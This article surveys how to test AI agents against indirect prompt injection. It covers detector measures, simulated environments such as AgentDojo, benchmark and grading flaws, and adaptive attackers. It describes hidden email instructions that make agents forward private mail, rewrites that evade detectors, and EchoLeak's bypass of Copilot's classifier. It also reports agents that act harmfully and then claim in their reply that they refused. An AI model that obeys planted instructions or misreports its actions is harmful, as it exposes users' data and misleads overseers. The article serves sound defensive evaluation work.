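# Testing AI agent security in simulated attacks: measuring the detector and the whole system together

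## What is tested, and why a detector's accuracy does not settle it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a mail program, a web browser or a command line. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's e-mail. The agent calls a tool that returns the messages, and their text becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next step. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private mail to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the stranger gets the mail without breaking into the account, because the agent already has permission to read and send mail.

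Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into content that the agent will read while working for an innocent user. Language models take in instructions and data as one run of text, and Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that an agent cannot separate the two by position alone. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists the ability to change its surroundings through tools as one of an agent's defining features. This ability is why misreading a message can lead an agent to send one. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had already found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

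Many systems use detectors to catch attacks. A detector is a classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, that labels a piece of content or a proposed action as an attack or as harmless. The inbox agent has two. One screens what the mail tool returns before the agent reads it, and the other screens each action the agent proposes before it runs. If the first detector misses a malicious message, the second might still flag an attempt to forward mail during a summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with the same design. One detector scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, while a second judges the agent's actions and sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

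To avoid using real private mail, testers build a simulated environment, a copy of the agent's working surroundings that they can reset after every run. It contains working tools, invented data, user tasks and places where an attacker can write. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one with mail, chat, banking and travel tools. After a run, a program can check the simulated outbox to see whether the agent sent out private mail.

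### Five measures

Two of the usual measures describe the detector and the other three describe the complete system.

| Measure | Formula | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | attacks flagged ÷ all attacks | share of malicious messages that the detector flags |
| False positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | share of ordinary messages that the detector flags |
| Attack success rate | attempts that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts | share of attacked runs in which private mail leaves the account |
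| Benign utility | user tasks completed ÷ user tasks run, with no attack present | share of clean inboxes that the agent summarizes correctly |
| Utility under attack | attacked runs with the user's task done and no side effects for the attacker ÷ all attacked runs | share of attacked inboxes that the agent summarizes correctly while forwarding nothing |

A tester can compute recall and the false positive rate from a set of labeled items and a record of which ones the detector flagged. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. For the three system measures, the tester has to run the agent through the whole task. The attack success rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. If a tester runs one scenario ten times and the attack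 works once, the rate is 10% over attempts, but 100% over scenarios if one success is enough to count the scenario as lost.

An experiment by Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, makes it possible to put both kinds of measure side by side. Biswas appended 210 malicious instructions to e-mails and tables and scored the results with released detectors. Separately, he gave the same documents to undefended language models to summarize and checked whether the models obeyed. Most of the instructions tried to change the form of the answer, for instance its language, and the rest tried to slip in a scam or misinformation. The models had no tools, so this is a simpler case than a forwarded mailbox. For ProtectAI-v2, an openly available detector, and a model with seven billion parameters, the published rates work out to roughly these counts:

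| | Attacker's goal achieved | Goal not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 36 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 88 | 143 |
| Total | 86 | 124 | 210 |

Recall is 67 ÷ 210, or 32%. The attack success rate is 86 ÷ 210, or 41%, because the flags stopped nothing in this experiment. Had the system withheld every flagged document, the 31 successes in the top row would have disappeared and the rate would have fallen to 55 ÷ 210, or 26%. For a single detector whose flags always block, and for attacks that stay the same, the relation is:

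attack success rate = (1 − recall) × success rate among the missed attacks

Here that is 0.68 × 0.38, again 26%. The second factor depends on the agent, so it can't be measured on the detector's test set. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) leaves this factor out and uses the share of attacks not flagged as a proxy for the attack success rate, so a recall of 99.4% becomes an attack success rate of 0.6%. On Biswas's counts, the same proxy would give 68%, far above either real figure. The proxy can also understate the attack success rate if the system does nothing effective with the flags.

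In the table, 46% of the flagged attacks worked, compared with 38% of the missed ones, a difference within the margin of error. ProtectAI-v2 was therefore not measurably better at catching attacks that worked than ones that failed. The 210 attacks also don't measure false alarms, which affect honest users. At the same threshold, which Biswas had set to flag 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, the detector flagged 40% of the clean documents.

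### Four ways in which the measures part

An agent may ignore an attack that the detector missed. In the inbox example, the agent reads the stranger's message and goes on summarizing. Agents ignored 88 of the 143 missed attacks in the table, and newer agents resist far more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the detectors on. With the safeguards off, the average success rate was 0.09%. These results are weak evidence about the detectors, because the models resisted almost every attack without them, and a detector with poor recall could have produced nearly the same result. The scenarios were more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success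 rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review on. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so the near-zero figures also don't show how often an attacker would succeed by tuning the message to the agent being attacked.

A detector's recall measures the share of attacks it flags, but protection depends on what the system does after a flag. The incoming-content detector that Anthropic describes adds a warning to the agent's context and passes the content along, so an attack can count as caught and still succeed if the agent disregards the warning. Engineers sometimes choose to run a detector in shadow mode, where it records violations without blocking them, which is useful for measurement but provides no protection. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) ran rule-based guardrails this way to count how many forbidden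 tool calls an unguarded agent makes.

Asking a person to decide is weaker enforcement than it looks. In a study that Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Still, if the inbox agent's second detector asks the user to approve or refuse a flagged action, the share of attacks stopped depends on the detector's recall multiplied by the rate at which users refuse the attacks it flags.

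False alarms can stop an agent from finishing its task even when there is no attacker. Liu ran fifteen detectors over the harmless tool outputs of 97 simulated tasks and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. ProtectAI-v2, at its default threshold, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. The share of tasks is higher mostly because each task has several outputs and a single false alarm blocks it. If a task has *k* outputs and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − false positive rate)^*k*. The tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs, which gives 71%. Some other detectors flagged no outputs and so blocked no tasks. Even very plain text could set off a false alarm; another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest attack score to a message confirming a password change.

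A detector's effect on a running agent can be large enough to change whether a safeguard seems worth using. When Debenedetti and colleagues added a ProtectAI detector that aborted the task at any alarm, the attack success rate over their scenarios fell from 57.7% to 8.0%. Benign utility also fell, from 69.0% to 41.5%, as did utility under attack, from 50.0% to 21.1%. The apparent security gain has to be weighed against these losses, since a system that aborts every task has an attack success rate of zero.

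The harm a false alarm does depends on the system around the detector. *WARD* (2026) compared guards for agents that browse the web. A guard with a false positive rate of 13.1% lowered task performance by 7.9%, a much smaller loss relative to that rate than in Liu's count, and one with a rate of 0.25% lowered it by 0.25%. In the product that Anthropic describes, the system tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm adds one retry. The system stops and calls for a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

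When attacks are rare, people reviewing alerts may see mostly false ones, even from a detector that does fairly well on a balanced test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

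Finally, attackers can respond to the detector. An attacker whose first message has no effect can reword it, or move the instruction to a calendar invitation that the mail detector never screens. Chu makes the general point that a defense at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Recall on a fixed collection of attacks measures how well the detector catches attacks written without knowledge of it. Biswas used an automatic rewriter, with no access to the detectors' inner workings, to rephrase genuine injections, and the detectors' miss rate rose to nearly one. He then checked whether the rewritten attacks still worked against a model, because rewording a message to evade a detector may also make it ineffective against the agent. Some still worked. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a single crafted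 e-mail could get past Microsoft's injection classifier and extract data from the assistant. Liu's attacks all come from public collections, so Liu treats the detection rates in that study as upper bounds. The false positive rates do not have this problem, because people sending legitimate mail are not trying to evade the detector.

### What a simulation offers that production logs do not

No simulation fully replaces logs from real use, which contain real attackers and real users, but these logs are a poor basis for the formulas above because nobody has labeled them. An attack that the detector missed and the agent ignored looks like any other e-mail, so the total number of attacks, which is the denominator of recall, is unknown. Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls for estimating false alarms but only 52 real dangerous actions for estimating misses, because each one required the agent to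 attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. These actions came from an overeager agent, with no attacker involved. The detector missed 17% of them, about nine actions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In a simulation, the tester knows the labels because they planted the attacks, and Liu shows that these labels can be exact. The environment came with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first replayed those calls without an attack or a language model, which gave outputs that were harmless by construction. Liu then planted an attack, replayed the same calls, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the matching output in the first run. Searching for the attack text would have been less reliable, because the environment reformats text when it returns it.

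A simulated inbox also resets after each run, so testers can send the same message many times, whereas a log holds only one outcome for each message. Repeated runs matter because a language model's output varies, and a message that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.

In a simulation, a tester can run the same attack with a safeguard on and off, which is the most important advantage for judging the safeguard. With logs, a tester can only compare different sessions. Anthropic did this for May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automatic checks. But the company examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use, and a model graded them. The people in the two groups may also have been doing different work.

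The study with paid testers avoided that problem because the automatic check judged the same commands the testers had seen. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed 6 that a person had refused. An equivalent test for the inbox agent would send the stranger's message to the same mailbox many times, with the detectors off and on, and count how often private mail leaks and how often the user still gets a correct summary.

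## Building the simulated environment and defining a successful attack

Before testers send the stranger's message to the inbox agent, they must build the mailbox and define what counts as a leak. Either choice can change the result as much as a safeguard does. If the attack text replaces information the user's task needs, the task fails whichever detector is used. If the definition of a leak is careless, testers can record an authorized e-mail as a successful attack.

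Most later environments either follow AgentDojo's design or deliberately depart from it. Debenedetti and colleagues divided AgentDojo into four environments, each with its own user tasks and attacker goals. Both are written as plain-language instructions, such as a user's request to pay the bill in a particular file or an attacker's instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 security cases.

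| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used. All of the growth is in Workspace, which now has 560 cases. These office tasks made up 38% of the collection in 2024 and now make up 59%, so success rates averaged over all cases are not directly comparable between the two versions.

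Several frontier models resist nearly all static attacks on these tasks. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fixed attack texts on 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal, and counted a pair as lost if any of the seven worked. Claude Opus 4.7 lost none of the pairs and GPT-5.5 lost 0.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 83.1%. On the banking tasks, the paper also pooled attacks from human experts and automated attackers who had adapted their texts, and the rates rose to 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% for GPT-5.5. The near-zero scores are therefore due in good part to the age of the attack texts, and they leave little room for a safeguard to show an improvement. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a static attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense. Adding the detector PIGuard reduced that to zero but also cut benign utility from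 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Who the attacker is and where it can write

AgentDojo marks certain fields, such as the body of an e-mail, as placeholders, and the test program fills them with attack text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this text sits inside realistic content instead of at the end of a tool's response. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which lets designers confirm that an agent doing the task will read the field containing the attack.

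The success rate of attacks depends heavily on how much of the agent's input the attacker can write. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there. The rate is unlikely to be similar for an agent that reads mostly internal documents.

Whether an instruction counts as an attack also depends on who owns the field it appears in. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between bystanders, who own content that the agent merely comes across, like the stranger's message in the inbox, and participants, who own content that the task relies on, like the supplier whose invoice the user wants paid. Any instruction from a bystander that redirects the agent is an attack. A participant has some legitimate influence, so *MetaPI* counts a participant's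 goal as an attack only if it goes beyond what that person may claim or decide. For example, a job applicant may describe herself as a security expert in her resume, but she may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire her. A supplier may change the amount on its own bill, but the same change made through an unrelated e-mail is an injection, because the sender has no say over the bill.

This rule affects the detector's score as well as the agent's. Without it, a benchmark might label an inflated invoice as an injection and count a miss when the detector doesn't flag it, even though the text contains no injection.

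What the attacker knows is set separately from what it can access. Wang and colleagues let the attacker know the agent's design, the defense and sometimes the user's task, but restricted it to fields it owns. *AgentDyn* (2026) leaves personal details out of its attacks, on the grounds that real attackers usually target many people at once. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, an attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed "the user", 46.1% when it used the right name and 23.2% when it used a wrong one. A test that gives the attacker the correct name therefore removes the risk of using a wrong one, which a real attacker would face.

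*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) turns these decisions into three explicit settings for each test: the component the attacker controls, the attack it uses, and a filter that decides whether the attack succeeded. A piece of code called an attack gateway wraps around an existing benchmark and inserts the attack as the agent works, so testers can reuse one attack in several environments. In one example, the attack success rate was 2.7% when a malicious user sought an undeserved refund and 39.1% when a malicious product catalog tried to extract the customer's personal data. All three settings changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered, but it does show why an agent's attack success rate means little unless the settings are reported with it.

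### User tasks, tools and the price of realism

User requests differ in how much they leave to the content the agent reads. A user might specify the recipient and amount of a payment, or ask the agent to pay the bill in a file, which leaves both details to the file. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks into three groups by how much the user had delegated. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, its attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the group with the most delegation, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% where the user had specified everything. The groups are small, but the order largely held in the other environments and with several kinds of defense. A likely reason is that an agent with an open-ended task is already looking for instructions in the content and can mistake the attacker's instruction for one of them. A tester can therefore change the attack success rate substantially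 by changing the mix of requests.

Older benchmarks tend to use closed requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks and found that all of them used direct tasks and template attacks that were not tailored to the task. *AgentDyn* keeps AgentDojo's structure but uses tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

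Tool outputs can likewise be fixed or live. In the simplest design, a tool returns the same text whatever the agent asks. AgentDojo's tools instead read and change a stored mailbox, calendar and set of accounts, so a message the agent sends appears in the outbox. A language model could also imitate the tools, which would save programming, but Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this option because an injection might fool that model as well as the agent.

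*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to real software than AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tool outputs depend on what the agent has already done, so the paper is not quite fair in criticizing it as static, with attacks embedded in hardcoded outputs. DTap has more than 50 environments in 14 domains, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal with the same tool interfaces and screens as the originals. Its test set contains 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of them with an attack or a malicious request. Building all this took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model fees.

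Wang and colleagues avoid much of that work by converting other researchers' benchmarks for usefulness into security tests. A language model examines a successful run without an attack, marks which content belongs to whom, and proposes attack goals that fit. The process produced 183 attacks that passed its checks, covering 107 of 150 tasks drawn from three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the language model's judgments about ownership and harm.

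Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, run a real agent platform, either OpenClaw or one of two related systems, and simulate only the outside Google services. Most benchmarks run a real model inside a small program that the researchers wrote themselves, which usually lacks the persistent memory, scheduler and extension loader of a commercial product. Because Niu and colleagues test the product itself, a failure in their test is a failure of the product. For an operator who wants to know about one deployed system, testing the real platform is probably more useful than surrounding a researcher-written agent with fifty realistic applications.

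The effect of realism on the results is harder to measure. In published results on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.47% of the time against the PromptArmor defense with GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer applications, attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% without a defense. But they also changed the model and let the attacker revise its texts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the more realistic environment.

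### The attacker's goals

Many tests give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's request, such as making the assistant print a fixed word. These attacks are easy to score, but they may also be easy to resist because an answer that abandons the user's task looks wrong.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested this with goals that stay close to the correct answer. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes, and the attacker wants it to give the start time as 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. A second, harmful kind of goal leaves the announcement accurate but adds the organizer's private phone number. Gong and colleagues gave seven models three attack attempts per sample. On language tasks, the near-correct but false goals succeeded more often than fixed, unrelated ones for every model, by between 9.3 and 35.8 percentage points.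 For the harmful goals, the increase was between 1.7 and 17.3 points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, attacks succeeded for 3.2% of the unrelated goals and 36.7% of the false ones. On tasks with tools, overall success rates were also higher for every model.

Wang and colleagues found a related pattern on AppWorld. Attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, for instance by changing the amount of a payment request, succeeded more often than attacks that asked for an extra action. In the inbox example, changing a date in the summary may be easier than getting the agent to forward the mailbox. A test that includes only the forwarding goal would miss this weakness, although a leaked mailbox may matter more to the user than a wrong date.

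An attacker's goal should also be harmful. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined Agent Security Bench, another widely used benchmark, and found that some of its attack tools did nothing harmful. Their filter let such outputs through, and the benchmark counted each call to one of these tools as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues discard any goal that fails a check for harm.

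Finally, the agent must be able to achieve the attacker's goal. One AgentDojo goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also e-mail the user's personal data to the attacker. Attacks with this goal succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-4o, often because the agent did only one of the two things. As a control, AgentDojo lets the tester give the attacker's goal to the agent as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot do it, its failure under attack is not evidence of security.

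### The harmless workload and the reset

Testers need runs without attacks to measure the false positive rate and benign utility, but some benchmarks omit one or both measures. InjecAgent, an early benchmark with fixed tool outputs, doesn't measure utility. Partly for this reason, Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that people should stop using it to evaluate security.

The harmless tasks must resemble the work that the safeguard could disturb. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that turns every tool output into an image before the model reads it, because models follow instructions in images less readily than instructions in text. The defense lowered success rates on customer-service tasks by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On software repairs, where one misread character can ruin an edit, success rates fell by 9 and 10 points for two of the three models, a drop that customer-service tasks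 alone would not have revealed.

Harmless items are difficult for a detector when they contain real instructions that the agent should act on, such as an invoice that asks for payment by Friday or a colleague's note with a list of steps to follow. If the simulated inbox holds only newsletters and greetings, the test will probably understate the false positive rate. A good way to use these items is to run the same inbox with and without the attacker's message, so that nothing else differs between the two runs.

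After each run, the environment has to return to its starting state, or a message sent in one run could still be in the outbox when the next one begins. DTap can restore any saved state and responds in the same way to the same actions. *SeClaw* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs each task in its own container, an isolated software environment that the tester can throw away. The reset has to include the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's coding agent stops after repeated refusals, so a count left over from an earlier run would end the next one too soon.

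Resetting the environment between tasks prevents a tester from measuring attacks that unfold over several tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues mention an injection that tells the agent to wait until the user assigns a task with the right tools. AgentDojo cannot test this because it clears the agent's context between tasks. Niu and colleagues include attacks on memory and configuration files that survive a restart. To cover such attacks, a tester can treat several user tasks in a row as one scenario and reset only at the end.

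### Flaws that pass for results

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in popular benchmarks that changed the published results. In several AgentDojo tasks, the attack text replaced content that the user's task needed. For example, one attack overwrote the items and amounts in a bill that the agent was supposed to pay. Even an agent that ignored the attack could not pay the bill correctly, and no detector could help because the amounts were gone. The benchmark still counted the failed task against utility under attack.

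Other tasks had checks that were too strict. In one, the agent had to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague, and it passed only if the colleague's inbox contained exactly one more message than before. An agent that sent the right summary plus a second message failed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected the checks and the placement of attacks. These corrections alone raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, a larger gain than many defenses offer.

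The correction to Agent Security Bench was larger. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted a call to one of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still contained the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The utility score, by contrast, could overstate how well agents did their tasks, because the tools returned the same text regardless of their inputs and the check only tested whether the agent had called the right ones. Some models got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

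A simple control would reveal the overwritten bill. The tester puts harmless filler where the attack would go and runs the user's task. If a capable agent fails a task that it completes in the untouched environment, the placement has destroyed something the task needs.

### Checks of the environment, judging models and strictness

An endpoint is the rule that determines a run's outcome from its record. AgentDojo's endpoints are short programs that compare the environment before and after the run, for example to check for a new transfer to the attacker's account. A language model could instead read the record and decide the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judging model.

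Programs that check the environment also catch harmful actions that the agent's final answer doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply, so anyone reading only the reply would have recorded a refusal.

A program that checks for exact text misses a leak that the agent has paraphrased. Wang and colleagues therefore use a program wherever the goal allows it and a judging model when the agent could leak the information in many forms. Niu and colleagues plant credentials with unique markers in the agent's files and search for the markers in nine places where data can leave, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. This works well for passwords, which are useless to the attacker unless copied exactly, and less well for the content of a private conversation.

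Any test of a detector depends on the point at which the rule counts an attack as successful. For goals that consist of a tool call, Wang and colleagues count the attack as successful once the agent requests the malicious call, whether or not the call runs. That works for measuring whether the agent obeyed, but a detector that screens proposed actions could block every such call without changing the measured success rate. To measure the effect of the inbox agent's second detector, the rule has to check whether the email was sent.

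Testers also have to decide how closely the agent's actions must match the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues scored the same runs in two ways. The strict rule required the exact outcome with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account counted as a failed attack. The relaxed rule also counted attempts with wrong or incomplete details as successes. They compared the two because their defense turns text into images, and a model might misread an account number. Strict scoring would then credit the defense for a reading error. For GPT-5.4 mini, the defense lowered the attack success rate from 29.2% to 7.7% under the strict rule and from 32.3% to 12.3% under the relaxed rule. The reductions are similar, at 21.5 and 20.0 points, so misreading explains little of the defense's effect. Across all ten models, the relaxed rule added at most 6.2 points to the attack success rate.

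Neither rule deals well with an agent that does nothing. In the AgentDojo trials of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. In the records, the agent often held back from financial actions when the request left details open. Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With this instruction, the seven static attacks together succeeded on 1.5% of the pairs, and the pooled adaptive attacks succeeded on 97.6% of the banking pairs. Those pooled attacks were also much stronger, so the increase does not measure the effect of the instruction alone. Still, the original zero was poor evidence that the agent could recognize an attack.

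Asking for clarification can protect the user if someone answers sensibly. In a simulation, usually nobody answers, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. But adding an instruction that makes the agent more autonomous means the tested agent is no longer the one that users have. It seems best to keep the product's own instructions for the main result and report clarification requests as a separate outcome. The more autonomous version can then show what the agent would do if the user told it to go ahead.

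Suppose the user asks the inbox agent to summarize the morning's mail and send the summary to an assistant, while the stranger's message asks for private mail. The possible outcomes then look like this:

| What the agent does | Attack succeeds, strict rule | Attack succeeds, relaxed rule | Counts toward utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the summary and forwards private mail to the attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
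| Sends the summary and forwards private mail to a mistyped address | No | Yes | No |
| Sends only the summary | No | No | Yes |
| Asks the user a question and stops | No | No | No |
| Produces a tool call that the environment cannot read | Invalid run | Invalid run | Invalid run |

### When the grader knows which runs contain an attack

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited an experiment of their own that had gone wrong. They had tested four small open models in an environment with simple tools. Some tools read data, such as the weather or an internal note, and another wrote to a mock outbox. The attacker controlled the tool descriptions, which the model uses to learn what each tool does. Each task ran with clean descriptions and with two poisoned versions containing an instruction to forward what the model retrieved. This attack differs from planting text in an e-mail,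 but the grading problem would be the same.

The first results showed successful attacks only under the poisoned descriptions, but they were unreliable because the grader had received a flag indicating whether the descriptions were poisoned. If the flag was on and the agent had used at least two tools, the grader recorded a successful attack without checking whether the user had requested those actions. An agent that read a note and wrote to the outbox exactly as the user instructed was therefore marked as compromised in a poisoned run, although the same behavior was marked as harmless in a clean run.

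Ahmed and Abbas wrote a new grader that saw only what the agent had done and what the user had authorized. Of 70 runs that the old grader had labeled as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, 58 turned out to be harmless completions of the user's task. The other 12 consisted of one genuine hijack attempt, one failed but harmless task and ten invalid runs. In three other cases, which the old grader had put in a more severe category, the agent did leak the protected note, copying it verbatim into an unauthorized message.

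The audit also showed that the 10,200 runs listed in the files contained only 180 distinct requests. These consisted of 15 tasks, or stimuli, each with three versions of the tool descriptions and four models (15 × 3 × 4 = 180). The other runs were repeats, which added no information because the models always chose their most likely next word and so gave the same output for the same input. A margin of error based on 10,200 observations would have been far too narrow. Even when the output varies and repeats are useful, running one e-mail a thousand times doesn't show how the models respond to other e-mails.

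Part of the planned experiment never took place. The files listed several families of attack text and several defenses, but the attack texts never reached the models. Runs labeled with different defenses had identical inputs and outputs, so comparing them could not show whether one defense worked better than another.

To catch the grading error, Ahmed and Abbas propose a treatment-invariance test. Let *B* be the record of what the agent did, including what the user had authorized, and let *T* be the label that says which version of the experiment the run belonged to. The endpoint *f* has to satisfy

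*f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁)

If the tester changes only the flag and keeps the behavior fixed, the outcome must stay the same. Changing only the flag altered 31 of the old grader's labels for successful attacks.

In the mail example, let *B* be a run in which the agent reads the inbox and sends one message, the summary, to the assistant. *T*₀ means that the inbox was clean, and *T*₁ that it contained the stranger's message. The rule "the attack succeeded if the inbox contained an attack and the agent sent mail" fails the test because it returns "no attack" for *T*₀ and "attack succeeded" for *T*₁. A better rule, "the attack succeeded if private mail went to an address that the user had not authorized", returns the same answer for both.

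A rule must pass this test, but passing doesn't make it correct. The rule "the attack succeeded if the agent sent any mail" passes because it ignores the label, but it is wrong in both cases because the user asked the agent to send the summary. The test can also miss a rule that uses the label indirectly, for instance through a field that an earlier program computed from it. A judging model that reads the whole record has a similar problem, because the record contains the attack text. Showing the judge only the user's request and the agent's actions reduces the influence of that text and makes it harder for an injection to reach the judge.

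Ahmed and Abbas counted invalid runs separately from resisted attacks. Under the corrected rule, 84 of the 180 requests had produced output that the environment could not interpret, including all 45 from one model. Counting these as resisted attacks would have made that model look perfectly secure. Among requests with poisoned descriptions and more than one tool, the three leaks are 2.7% of all 112 and 5% of the 60 with valid output. Reporting both rates shows how much the result depends on the invalid runs.

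Even a careful rule can be disputed. Two reviewers classified the 96 interpretable requests without knowing which runs were poisoned. They agreed with each other on all 96 but differed from the corrected grader on four. In one of the four, the agent had sent a harmless weather report to an unauthorized address. The reviewers counted this as a successful attack, while the grader marked it as an attempt because the agent had sent no protected data. Both readings are reasonable, and testers should choose between them before seeing the results.

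### Does the score measure security?

A measurement has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it captures what it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The review covers articles up to 2024 on all kinds of abilities, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in agent security today. Reviewers also agreed only moderately when a sample of the articles was read a second time.

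The recommendation to measure the intended property and nothing else is especially hard to follow with attack success rates. In the AgentDojo tests of 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction. Its low attack success rate then reflects incompetence, and upgrading to a better model could make the product less safe. Bean and colleagues advise measuring such side abilities separately. AgentDojo's control does this for the attacker's goal by testing how often the agent completes it when the user asks. An attack success rate of 20% is more worrying if the agent completes the goal in only 40% of runs at the user's request than if it does so every time.

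A test can also count the agent's own mistakes as successful attacks, which inflates the success rate. An agent may put the wrong starting time in an announcement, or send a message to the wrong person, with no attacker present. Gong and colleagues exclude any deviation they had already seen in a run without an attack, and Wang and colleagues reject a success condition that is already true in the clean run. If the agent's output varies, one clean run may not catch such an error. If the inbox agent sends private mail to the wrong address in 2 of 100 clean runs and 5 of 100 attacked runs, the attack can account for only about three of the five leaks.

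## Choosing the simulated attacker and its budget

The tester still has to write the stranger's message, and could copy an attack text from a public collection and run it once. A real attacker would more likely send a message, see whether anything comes back, and write a better one. An attack is static if its author fixed the text before knowing the system under test, and adaptive if the attacker revises the text based on how the system behaves. The choice can reverse a test's result, because some safeguards that stop every static attack let most adaptive ones through.

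### Five kinds of attacker

Testers can choose from the five kinds of attacker in the table below. The fixed text comes with AgentDojo, and the language model that revises its attempts comes from *AutoDojo*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition for human testers and also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model after each batch of tries to make high-scoring tries more likely. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built the team of agents described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

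| Attacker | What it knows | Feedback | Cost | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Nothing about the tested system | None | One run per scenario | Yes, exactly |
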